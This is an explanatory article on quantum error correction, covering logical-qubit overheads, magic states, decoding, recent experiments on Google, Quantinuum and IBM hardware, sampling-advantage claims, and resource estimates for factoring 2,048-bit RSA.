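Reaching an error rate below one in a trillion takes 881 physical qubits per logical qubit when Λ is 10, and 9,521 when Λ is 2. Both values are realistic. Google measured a Λ of 2.14 on a superconducting chip, and *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a Λ of about 12 on a trapped-ion machine, though with a different code.

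Better physical qubits therefore help more than extra ones. At distance 27 the exponent is 14, so halving the physical error rate cuts the logical error rate by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. Real devices may gain less. When Google's researchers deliberately added errors to their chip, they measured exponents about 80% of the ideal, and they suspect the shortfall comes from errors that hit several qubits at once.

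### Why computing is harder than storing

A machine can store a logical qubit just by repeating the checks, but to compute with it, the machine must change the encoded state without decoding it, because a decoded qubit has no protection. The simplest safe method is to apply a gate to each physical qubit separately. A faulty gate then damages only one qubit in the block, and the code can correct that error.

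This method works for some gates. In the colour code, a relative of the surface code, they include the Hadamard gate, the controlled-NOT and the S gate, which multiplies the amplitude for 1 by i. Lavasani and colleagues at Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used the method on their machine, which can connect any ion to any other. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) describes how machines that use the surface code perform most gates by changing which checks they measure along the grid's edges.

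These three gates and their combinations are called Clifford gates. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts from 0s and uses only Clifford gates, so they give no exponential speedup. A quantum computer needs at least one more kind of gate, such as the Toffoli gate or the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude for 1 by e^(iπ/4), rotating it by an eighth of a full turn. In 2009, Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved that no error-correcting code can provide a complete set of gates by acting on each physical qubit separately.

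The usual way around this is to prepare a magic state, a logical qubit with amplitudes of 0.71 for 0 and 0.71 × e^(iπ/4) for 1. To apply a T gate to a data qubit with amplitudes a and b, the machine performs a controlled-NOT from the data qubit to the magic state and then measures the magic state. If the result is 0, the data qubit has amplitudes a and b × e^(iπ/4), as the T gate requires. If the result is 1, it has amplitudes a and b × e^(−iπ/4), and an S gate corrects the phase. Either way, the measurement uses up the magic state.

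The data qubit goes through only Clifford gates, so the hard part is making a good magic state. The machine can test each magic state before it touches the data and discard any that fail.

### Making magic states cheaper

For about two decades, the most efficient method was distillation, which combines several noisy magic states and keeps the output only if a set of checks passes. The standard version turns 15 states with error rate p into one with an error rate of about 35p³, so an error rate of 0.001 falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Every step uses full-size logical qubits, so distillation takes a lot of hardware and time. In Fowler and colleagues' 2012 design, producing one magic state occupied about 800,000 physical qubits for 100 microseconds, and magic-state production took up more than 94% of a machine built for factoring. Designers still often estimate the resources an algorithm needs by counting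 its T and Toffoli gates.

Gidney, Shutty and Jones (2024), in *Magic state cultivation*, proposed a method that uses fewer resources and improves a single state. The machine first creates a rough magic state in a tiny colour code. It then tests the state repeatedly while enlarging the code, and starts again if any check reveals an error. Finally, it quickly expands the code into a large surface code, because the small one could not protect such a good state for long. The team called this last stage the escape and found it by far the hardest to get working well.

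In simulations with one physical error per thousand operations, the method produced about two faulty states per billion. It discarded 99% of attempts, but about 85% of attempts failed before the escape, while the patch was still small and used few qubit-rounds (qubits multiplied by cycles). Overall, it used about a tenth as many qubit-rounds as earlier methods. Halving the physical error rate cut the final error rate about 50-fold and the number of qubit-rounds tenfold.

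Later work found two problems with these estimates. Circuits with many T gates are very slow to simulate, so Gidney and colleagues replaced them with S gates and doubled the resulting error rate, an adjustment they could test only on a smaller version of the method. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (Balada Gaggioli and Mareček, 2026) proves that, for a single check on a perfectly encoded state, this substitution never understates a design's fault tolerance but can overstate it. The checks now in use also tolerate at most about half the faults that their code allows, or two instead of four at distance five. The paper gives checks that avoid this loss and need only connections between neighbouring qubits, so this second problem looks fixable.

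The second problem is the escape, where earlier estimates assumed that the decoder could decide whether to keep the magic state by using a final measurement that would destroy it. Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation*, simulated the decision using only the checks available while the state survives. For the colour-code version, the resources needed rose by only 10% at a target of one error in ten million, but by a factor of 3.7 at one in a billion. A surface-code version needed about five times its earlier estimate. If distillation still needs the same resources, a 3.7-fold increase would reduce cultivation's tenfold advantage to less than threefold.

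*A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026) describes a third method, code-switching, which prepares the state in a 15-qubit code where the T gate does work qubit by qubit, then transfers it to a 7-qubit code.

### Decoding fast enough

In the surface code, a chain of errors usually changes one check at each end, so a common decoder pairs up the changed checks using the shortest total length of chains. An ordinary computer can do this quickly for a small grid, but the quantum computer constantly produces new results. At distance 27, each logical qubit gives 728 check results per cycle. With Google's cycle time of 1.1 microseconds, a thousand such qubits would produce about 80 gigabytes a second.

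T gates make timing critical because the machine can't determine whether it needs the correcting S gate until the decoder has interpreted the measurement. Suppose the decoder takes two microseconds to process each microsecond of data, and the first T gate has to wait for it to process 10 microseconds of data. That takes 20 microseconds, during which the checks produce another 20 microseconds of data, so the next wait is 40 microseconds. The thirtieth T gate would wait about three hours and the fortieth about four months.

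A decoder that keeps pace overall must also return each answer quickly. Google's real-time decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for a million cycles, but took 63 microseconds on average, or about 57 cycles, to return its final answer. It was also less accurate, with a logical error rate about 30% higher than that of a neural network that took 24 microseconds per cycle, which is far too slow for live use. A newer neural network, described in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025), keeps up with the surface code to distance 11. That is about half the distance listed in the table above for a one-in-a-trillion error rate at Λ = 10.

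Slower machines give decoders more time to work. Lavasani and colleagues' neural decoders take a few hundred microseconds per round of checks, roughly a tenth of the time their trapped-ion machine needs to carry out the checks. But they ran the decoders after the experiment, so they have not yet shown them correcting errors while a computation is running.

### Fewer qubits, longer connections

The surface code uses qubits inefficiently. At distance 7, it needs 49 data qubits to store one logical qubit, a rate of about 2%, and the rate falls as the distance grows. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives this as the main reason researchers are exploring high-rate codes, which store many logical qubits in one block.

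IBM researchers published a code in 2024 that stores 12 logical qubits at distance 12 in 288 physical qubits, half for data and half for checks. Twelve surface-code patches of the same distance would need 3,444 physical qubits. But each check in the IBM code involves six data qubits, some of them far away on the chip.

On a flat surface, a code needs connections between distant qubits to improve on the surface code by more than a constant factor. In 2010, Sergey Bravyi, David Poulin and Barbara Terhal proved that if qubits lie on a flat surface and every check involves only nearby ones, the number of physical qubits must grow at least in proportion to kd², where k is the number of logical qubits and d is the code's distance. The surface code already grows at that rate. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* shows that suitable codes with long-range checks could keep the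 number of physical qubits per logical qubit constant, however long the computation.

How hard this is depends on the hardware. Atoms and ions can be moved next to each other, while superconducting qubits are fixed in place and need long wires that cross without interfering. High-rate codes are also harder to compute with, because many logical qubits share the same physical qubits and a gate meant for one can easily affect the others. They are harder to decode too, because a single error often changes more than two checks, so the decoder can't simply pair up the changed checks.

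## What have error-corrected quantum machines done so far?

Experiments on several machines have shown that a logical qubit becomes more reliable as its code grows. Most of the evidence comes from memory experiments, in which the machine prepares a logical qubit in a known state, repeats the error checks and then measures the qubit. A run fails if the decoder's corrected result differs from the starting state. Memory experiments don't compute anything, and tests of logical gates are newer and smaller.

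### Google's Willow

In August 2024, Google presented the first surface code shown to work below threshold. Its Willow chip has 105 superconducting qubits, and the largest code, at distance 7, used 101 of them. Forty-nine held data, 48 ran checks and four dealt with leakage out of the 0 and 1 states. The logical error rate was 0.143% per cycle, and Λ was 2.14. According to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, which is 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in the code but only about 265 cycles.

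A code this small fails too often to reveal rare problems, so the team also ran repetition codes on a 72-qubit chip. These protect against either bit flips or phase flips, not both, and can reach much greater distances with few qubits. The test ran for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours. At the greatest distances, the error rate stopped falling at about one in ten billion. The worst failures came from six bursts of errors, roughly one an hour, that each hit about 30 neighbouring qubits and died away over about 400 microseconds. The team didn't know what caused them. Earlier Google chips had a different kind of burst about every 10 seconds, which the team largely eliminated by redesigning the Josephson junctions.

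Google has since roughly halved Willow's error rate at distance 7, to 0.0772% per cycle according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the chip's control settings by trial and error. Google Research's *Towards a quantum computer that learns from its errors* reports that this cut errors by 20% beyond what human experts had achieved. A better decoder and a more mature chip also helped. The same project ran a distance-5 colour code with an error rate of 0.82% per cycle, according to *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025).

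*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors also fell as code distance increased on an IBM chip that customers can use over the internet.

### Quantinuum's Helios

Quantinuum's Helios computer holds 98 barium ions and can move any two of them together. In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported memory experiments with colour codes at three distances, each run lasting 20 cycles:

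| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Error per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column is the share of failed runs divided by 20.5, which allows half a cycle's worth of error for preparing the qubit. A fit through the three distances gives a Λ of about 12. At distance 5, Helios made about 200 times fewer errors per cycle than Willow did with the same kind of code.

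The distance-7 error rate is based on only three failures. Under counting statistics, three failures would be plausible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be between 1 and 15 errors per million cycles. Errors fell 14-fold from distance 3 to 5 and only about 8-fold from 5 to 7, but with so few failures the difference may be chance.

Much of the improvement came from dealing with leakage. Two of a barium ion's eight lowest energy levels represent 0 and 1, and an ion in any of the other six has leaked. A leaked ion spoils every gate it takes part in until it is reset. Helios fires laser pulses that push leaked ions into short-lived higher states, from which they often fall back to 0 or 1, a technique Quantinuum calls leakage repumping. An ion may return with the wrong value, but the code can correct that as an ordinary error. Three rounds of pulses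 cut leakage 6.5-fold, and they add no time because the machine fires them while it cools and moves the ions. Helios also regularly swaps data qubits for fresh ones. Adding the pulses to this swapping cut the logical error rate 4-fold at distance 3 and 8-fold at distance 5.

Lavasani and colleagues simulated the machine to estimate where its remaining errors come from. They attributed 43% to two-qubit gates, 36% to errors in waiting ions (mostly connected with moving them), and 13% to the disturbance from measuring and resetting other ions. Leakage contributes to all three and accounts for 41% in total.

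The team decoded everything offline, mainly with Tesseract, a program that is generally too slow for live use. Another program, Frontier, was about as accurate and, in timings on a laptop, fast enough to keep up with the machine. The team's two neural decoders are also fast enough, but they failed on 29 and 37 of the distance-5 runs, compared with 17 for Tesseract, and their Λ was 7 or 8.

The team also tested gates by running random sequences of up to 209 Clifford operations on pairs of logical qubits. The error per operation was 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5, compared with 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ for unprotected ions. Two distance-7 blocks would need 146 qubits, more than Helios has. The sequences contained no T gates, so an ordinary computer could simulate them easily.

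### How many qubits for one error in a million cycles?

An error rate of one in a million would let a program run for about a million steps, which people in the field call the megaquop regime. On Willow's 2024 figures, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 1,430. Each increase of two in the code's distance divides the error rate by Λ, which is 2.14 for Willow, so the code needs ten such increases, from distance 7 to distance 27. The predicted error rate is then 7 × 10⁻⁷, and each logical qubit takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits. Helios needs only one increase, to distance 9, which would divide its error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ by 12 to give 4 × 10⁻⁷. Its colour code would then use 121 qubits, 61 for data and 60 for checks.

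Both estimates assume that Λ stays constant as codes grow. Willow's estimate is sensitive to this assumption because it extrapolates over ten steps. It rises to 1,681 qubits with Google's other offline decoder, which gave a Λ of 2.04 and an error rate of 0.171%, and falls to 1,249 with the newer rate of 0.0772% and an unchanged Λ. Helios's estimate is sensitive to the three failures. If the true rate at distance 7 is 9 × 10⁻⁶ and Λ is 8, distance 9 narrowly misses the target and distance 11 takes 181 qubits, still far fewer than Willow needs.

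The estimates also assume that a larger machine would work as well as today's. Helios is too small for even one distance-9 block, and a bigger trap may have to move its ions farther, and transport is already one of Helios's main sources of error. The hourly bursts on Google's chip are too rare to matter at an error rate of one in a million, but they would matter at one in a trillion. Helios is also much slower than Willow. Its cycles last a few milliseconds, so a million of them would take roughly an hour, compared with about a second on Willow.

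Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the Helios work, said in a statement quoted by Live Science that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough to be useful with fewer than a million physical qubits.

### From storing to computing

A machine can store logical qubits well and still compute with them poorly. Surface-code machines often perform gates by merging and splitting patches of qubits, and the outcome depends on check results from several cycles. A fault that makes the same check wrong cycle after cycle can ruin such a gate, though it may do little harm to a stored qubit.

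Google tested Willow for these faults in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026). The test uses a grid that stores no logical qubit. Its check results must multiply to a known value, and the decoder has to recover that value despite the errors. At first, each extra cycle of checks cut the error by half or more, but after about ten cycles, each one cut it by only about 9%. Heat was occasionally lifting a data qubit into a higher energy level that Willow's leakage removal doesn't target, and the qubit then corrupted nearby checks for many cycles. Google mostly fixed this by making the qubits take turns storing data and running checks, so that each is regularly reset. With this fix, the error after 60 cycles was a hundredth of what it had been, and the main remaining limit was bursts of errors caused by radiation.

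Whole logical operations improve by less than Willow's Λ of 2.14 with each step in distance. For a block of cycles suited to a logical gate, the combined storage and timing error fell by a factor of only 1.42 per step. Most of the gap arises because larger codes need longer blocks. The best block length rose from 4 cycles at distance 3 to 9 at distance 7, about 1.5-fold per step, and 2.14 divided by 1.5 is 1.43. Measurement errors also matter more for gates, contributing 21% of the timing error but only 5% of the storage error.

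In September 2026, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues tested a code designed for computing in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*. The C₄-Helix code stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits at distance 6. On Helios, its error rate was 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per logical qubit per cycle, close to that of the distance-5 colour code, which needs about twice as many data qubits per logical qubit. This measurement covered only one type of logical error, which the team expects to be the more common one. The error per random two-qubit Clifford operation was 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about a quarter of the rate for unprotected ions. Many of the code's logical gates need only single-qubit operations and a relabelling of the ions in software, which keeps their overhead low.

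For the main results, the team kept every run and corrected the errors. When it discarded the 0.4% of memory runs with the lowest decoder confidence, the error rate fell to about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The team also entangled the code's two qubits with a distance-5 surface code, which could one day supply magic states, but the team didn't inject any. It decoded the memory experiment offline.

In 2025, a Harvard-led team demonstrated more of the necessary parts, though in separate experiments rather than in one long program. Its machine used up to 448 neutral atoms held and moved by laser light. In its surface-code tests, increasing the code distance by one step cut errors 2.14-fold, the same factor as on Willow, but the test ran for only four rounds. The team also ran gates between logical qubits and used a 15-qubit code in which the T gate works atom by atom. By reusing atoms in the middle of a run,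 it carried out circuits with dozens of logical qubits. The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Crosses Key Quantum Error Correction Threshold* describes two earlier Quantinuum experiments that produced magic states and a non-Clifford gate with fewer errors than the machine's physical gates.

To apply T gates through magic states, a machine has to use the decoder's results while the program runs. Willow's live decoder kept up with the chip, but its output never went back into the logical circuit, according to *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026). In December 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced a computation on Helios that did feed the results back. Seven times during the run, a GPU decoded the check results and the output determined Helios's next operation, so the program could take any of 128 paths. The computation coupled two codes. One of them, Bring's code,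 encodes eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones and is hard to decode. In an earlier demonstration on Helios, cited by *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), GPU decoding of this code took a median of 67 microseconds.

In a separate test, decoding cut the error rate from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations. At that rate, a program of 100 layers would still fail about half the time. These figures come from a company press release, but using the decoder's results during a run is still an advance over decoding afterward.

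### Correction and detection

A machine that only detects errors has to discard every run that fails a check, but it can use a code of distance 2, which takes far fewer qubits. That is how Infleqtion, an American company, could announce 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the company's distance-2 code can't correct errors, so a count of logical qubits means little without the code distance.

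| Machine | Code | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | Surface, distance 7 | 1 | 101 | Correction, offline |
| Harvard-led atom array, 2025 | Surface and others | Dozens | Up to 448 | Correction in the surface-code tests |
| Helios, September 2026 | C₄-Helix, distance 6 | 2 | 20 for data | Correction, offline |
| Helios, October 2026 | Colour, distance 7 | 1 | 73 | Correction, offline |
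| Helios, December 2026 | Bring's code and another | 8 in Bring's code | 30 in Bring's code | Correction during the run |
| Infleqtion, September 2026 | Distance 2 | 30 | 80 | Detection |
| IBM, July 2026 | Checks spread over the circuit | 70 | 97 | Detection |

IBM's result, with the largest number of logical qubits in the table, comes from a sampling experiment.

### What sampling experiments prove

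Google's 2019 experiment used a task called random-circuit sampling, in which interference makes some output bit strings more likely than others. To imitate the output, a classical computer has to work out those probabilities, and with known methods the work grows exponentially as the circuits grow. A convincing result would show that a real machine can use its enormous number of amplitudes.

Such a result is hard to establish because nobody can prove that classical computers need a long time. Researchers can only estimate how long the best known program would take. In 2019 Google estimated 10,000 years, but other researchers soon estimated two and a half days on a supercomputer. Later programs took days on a small group of GPUs, then hours, then minutes. Eventually one produced better samples than the quantum chip in less time, as Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling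 of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*.

Checking the quantum computer's output is also difficult. The usual score, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect machine, compares the measured strings with their ideal probabilities. Those probabilities have to be calculated on a classical computer, which is infeasible for the hardest circuits, so experimenters extrapolate from easier ones. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.0023 for a 61-qubit circuit on IBM's Nighthawk chip. The chip produced a million samples in 19 seconds, and they estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need more than a century to match them. That estimate, like Google's in 2019, is for a particular classical method.

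### IBM's certificate and the classical replies

IBM and the University of Chicago designed their experiment to check the accuracy of a circuit that is hard to simulate (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*). The machine first runs a circuit made only of Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can calculate what that circuit should produce, so the team can measure its fidelity, which is how closely the machine's state matches the ideal one (1 is a perfect match). Extra qubits check for errors, and the team keeps only the runs in which no check fails. The team then adds T gates to make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where they don't disturb the checks. On IBM's chips, a T gate only changes the software's timing of later pulses and adds no noise of its own. The hard circuit should therefore be almost as accurate as the easy one, and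 the team can put a lower bound on its fidelity without simulating it.

The bound requires fewer assumptions about noise than the usual score, but it still relies on a model of the device. Someone who saw only the output strings could not confirm that a quantum computer had produced them.

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that it had used the method to run 70 logical qubits through 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM called the method error correction, although the method only detects errors.

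Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs. IBM had arranged the 70 qubits in a line, so the simulation could move from one qubit to the next instead of following the circuit forwards in time. With this method, the T gates added no difficulty. The calculation also gave a score of 0.35, consistent with IBM's guarantee of at least 0.284, so the certificate had worked even though the claim of classical hardness had failed.

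Martiel and colleagues then joined the ends of the line into a ring and ran a new circuit with 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates. They certified a fidelity of at least 0.349, compared with about 0.003 for the circuit without checks. Only about one run in 2,600 passed the checks. Even if errors scrambled every run, about one in 4,096 would pass 12 independent checks by chance, so it isn't surprising that many of the runs that passed were faulty.

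In November, Qiu and colleagues imitated this experiment too. Using eight GPUs, they produced the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with the quantum computer's 870, and with a much higher fidelity of at least 0.908. They chose the first 44 bits of each string at random, because the circuit makes all 44-bit beginnings almost equally likely, and then calculated the probabilities of the last 20 bits exactly.

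They trace the weakness to the certificate. A T gate leaves the checks undisturbed only where they would also miss a stray phase flip. Good checks leave few such places, most of them near the end of the circuit. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers and only one was in the first 50. A late T gate can affect only a few output qubits, so it adds little to the computation needed to simulate the circuit. Qiu and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every circuit, since some can have many T gates without losing certified fidelity.

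Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission, IBM's team posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. Their methods cannot handle this version, and nobody has yet reported simulating it. However, it has only seven checks, and its certified fidelity is 0.162, less than half the previous figure.

### Has a quantum computer beaten classical methods on a useful problem?

There is no accepted example yet of a practical application. Manabe and colleagues describe random-circuit sampling as a benchmark, not an application. Qiu and colleagues write that simulating quantum matter or factoring large numbers will need fault-tolerant machines that don't exist.

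Some experiments have come closer to tasks people care about. One 127-qubit machine simulated how a system of interacting spins changes over time, the kind of problem physicists want to solve, but classical programs reproduced its measurements. Other experiments have used quantum sampling to certify that numbers are truly random, which could be valuable in cryptography, though for now a classical supercomputer has to do the checking.

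## How large a quantum computer do useful problems need?

No existing quantum computer is big enough to factor large numbers or simulate matter, but researchers can calculate how big a machine each task would take, which is called a resource estimate. The algorithm determines the number of logical qubits and the number of T or Toffoli gates. Longer programs need logical qubits with lower error rates, which require a larger code distance and therefore more physical qubits per logical qubit. The running time depends on how long each gate takes and how many gates can run at once.

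Most estimates are for the same test problem, factoring a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in RSA, a common encryption system. The number is public, and anyone who finds its two prime factors can read the messages it protects. No known classical method could find the factors in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check them instantly.

### Counting logical qubits and gates

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) explains the algorithm by factoring 77. The method starts with a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18, and divides each of its powers by 77. The remainders run 18, 16, 57 and so on until the 30th power leaves 1, after which the sequence repeats. The 15th power, halfway through the cycle, leaves 43. The numbers on either side of 43 are 42, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44, which shares the factor 11. Some starting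 numbers fail, such as 15, whose cycle has length 5 and so has no halfway point, but at least half of them work.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the cycle. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of many powers and uses interference to find how often they repeat. Nearly all of its work is calculating the remainders.

In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do this arithmetic for a 2,048-bit number without a register of at least 2,048 logical qubits, which had seemed necessary. They used the fact that a few small remainders can identify a larger number. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 20 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 7. Their method works with many small primes, one at a time, so it never stores a large intermediate result. But it takes about 2 trillion Toffoli gates,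 compared with about 3 billion for the best earlier method.

Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut that number more than a hundredfold, to 6.5 billion gates. His version uses about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the running total. The only large register left holds the exponent in 1,280 qubits, so the program needs about 1,400 logical qubits at its peak. Each run yields only part of the answer, and the 6.5 billion gates are the total for about nine runs.

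### From logical to physical qubits

Each of Gidney's runs takes about 12 hours, or 43 billion cycles of one microsecond. The machine has to protect up to 1,600 logical qubits, including idle space, which makes about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. If the probability of an error at each opportunity is 10⁻¹⁵, a run has a 93% chance of finishing without one.

Gidney assumes that one physical operation in a thousand fails. A surface code then reaches an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ at distance 25, which takes 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit, including the space between patches. Idle logical qubits can be packed more tightly with a technique called yoking, which adds parity checks across groups of patches so that each patch can be smaller.

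| Part of the machine | Surface-code patches or logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for waiting qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Storage for qubits in use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Gates and magic states | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | | | 897,864 |

Six magic-state factories together supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. A 33-bit addition uses 32 of these gates one after another, and Gidney allows 2 milliseconds for it. All the operations together take 12.07 hours per run, and 9.2 runs, plus a few repeats after logical errors, take 4.96 days. Gidney rounds the estimate up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack.

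### Where the savings came from

In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million qubits and 8 hours. Both estimates assume the same hardware, so a better machine accounts for none of the 22-fold reduction in qubits. The number of logical qubits fell from about 6,200 to 1,400, a factor of 4.4. Better codes and magic states that take fewer resources to make account for the remaining factor of five. The later, higher estimates for magic-state cultivation matter little here because they add only about 10% to the colour-code version at the error rate Gidney needs, one in ten million.

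The 2025 design uses fewer qubits but runs 15 times as long. Multiplying qubits by days gives 6.7 million for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a reduction of only a third. Gidney mostly reduced the number of qubits by lengthening the run, which makes sense if building the machine is harder than running it for a week.

Algorithms can still improve. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using a language model to search for more efficient circuits, and its total is less than a sixth of Gidney's 6.5 billion gates. But Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of physical qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware, and later work supports him. *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements* (Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues, 2026) keeps a grid in which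 neighbouring qubits are connected, but moves waiting qubits into a separate memory, since each logical qubit in Gidney's program is idle about 96% of the time. This design needs 381,000 qubits for 9.2 days. Reducing that to 190,000 qubits required assuming long-range connections in the memory.

The larger reductions all come from more demanding hardware:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, replace the surface code with high-rate codes and get below 100,000 qubits, for a running time of about a month. Their start-up, Iceberg Quantum, designs such codes. Each qubit needs up to ten connections, some of which have to cross, whereas the surface code needs four that don't.
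- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use movable neutral atoms. These allow even denser codes, one of which holds 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits.
- Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, use cat qubits. These superconducting circuits store 0 and 1 in two opposite oscillations of a microwave field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion, so the code mainly has to correct phase flips.

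In the estimate for cat qubits, the program needs 1,433 logical qubits, about as many as Gidney's, so the algorithm explains almost none of the reduction in physical qubits. With simple repetition codes, the machine would need 49,649 physical qubits, about 18 times fewer than Gidney's, mainly because the estimate assumes that bit flips hardly ever happen. A high-rate code would more than halve that number, to 22,593.

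| Estimate | Physical qubits | Error rate | Connections | Cycle time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 0.1% | Neighbours on a grid | 1 microsecond | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | 0.1% | Neighbours on a grid | 1 microsecond | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | Longer-range, within blocks | 1 microsecond | A month |
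| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | About 0.1% | Movable atoms | 1 millisecond | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 0.05% for phase flips, no bit flips | Two-layer chip | 1 microsecond | 3.14 days |

### Trading qubits for time

The cycle time in the estimate for atoms is a thousand times longer than in the others. If a machine with 1-millisecond cycles ran Gidney's program strictly one step after another, his five days would become 5,000 days, or about 14 years. Finishing sooner with the same cycle time would require doing more of the work in parallel, which takes more qubits.

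Webster and colleagues calculate that with a 1-millisecond cycle and the same error rate, their design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month, about a hundred times as many as with a 1-microsecond cycle. At an error rate of 0.01%, which they consider typical of trapped ions, the number falls to 2.7 million. The design adds processing units that all read from one memory, so it doesn't have to store another copy of the data for each unit.

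Cain and colleagues' smaller machines would take much longer to run. Their design with 13,255 atoms takes about 133 cycles for each Toffoli gate, so at 1 millisecond a cycle, 6.5 billion gates would take 27 years. By the same calculation, their smallest design for RSA, with 11,033 atoms, would take just over a century. Mundada and colleagues estimate about 120 years and call it unfeasible. That is fair for this machine, but the design with 102,000 atoms would finish in 97 days by running up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once.

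Cat qubits, which have a faster cycle, offer the same trade-off between qubit count and running time. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a design with 610,530 cat qubits would run the program in 1.25 hours. It would use 27 times as many qubits as the smaller design and be 60 times as fast. They extrapolated this estimate from the smaller design and did not compile the larger one in the same detail.

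Extra qubits can't remove every delay, because some gates must wait for the decoded results of earlier measurements. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) cites a figure of 2.14 billion successive layers of measurements for the 2019 circuit. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to respond to each layer, the circuit takes at least 5.9 hours to run, however many qubits the machine has.

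### What nobody has tested

The estimates near or below 100,000 qubits depend on logical gates and decoders for large high-rate codes, and no experiment has tested either at the size required. Quantinuum's Helios has decoded a high-rate code during a computation, but the code held eight logical qubits, compared with 1,480 in Cain and colleagues' largest block.

To compute with one of these blocks, a machine attaches helper qubits and uses them to measure a chosen combination of logical qubits, a method called code surgery. Cain and colleagues found surgery on their largest blocks so hard to design and check that they move the data to a smaller block for each computation. In their simulations, surgery on the smaller block had an error rate within a factor of ten of the block's own. But their 97-day estimate also requires surgery for more than a thousand gates in parallel, while the simulations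 they cite covered about ten measurements at a time. They also had to extrapolate the error rates of the largest codes, because errors became too rare to simulate directly.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar criticism of Pinnacle in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, writing that its codes lack efficient decoders and extensive simulations. They also argue that a grid with half a million qubits might be easier to build than a smaller chip with so many connections. Google has a stake in that argument because it builds grid-based chips, but the lack of an efficient decoder is a real problem. Mundada and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they describe Pinnacle's connections as arbitrary, because Webster and colleagues require connections only within blocks of a fixed size, however large the machine becomes.

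The estimate for cat qubits depends on an even stronger assumption, that each qubit goes about a hundred years between bit flips, which is far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were only about an hour, a second layer of error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits. That is still a small machine, so the hundred-year interval isn't essential, provided that engineers can reach an hour in qubits that also perform gates well.

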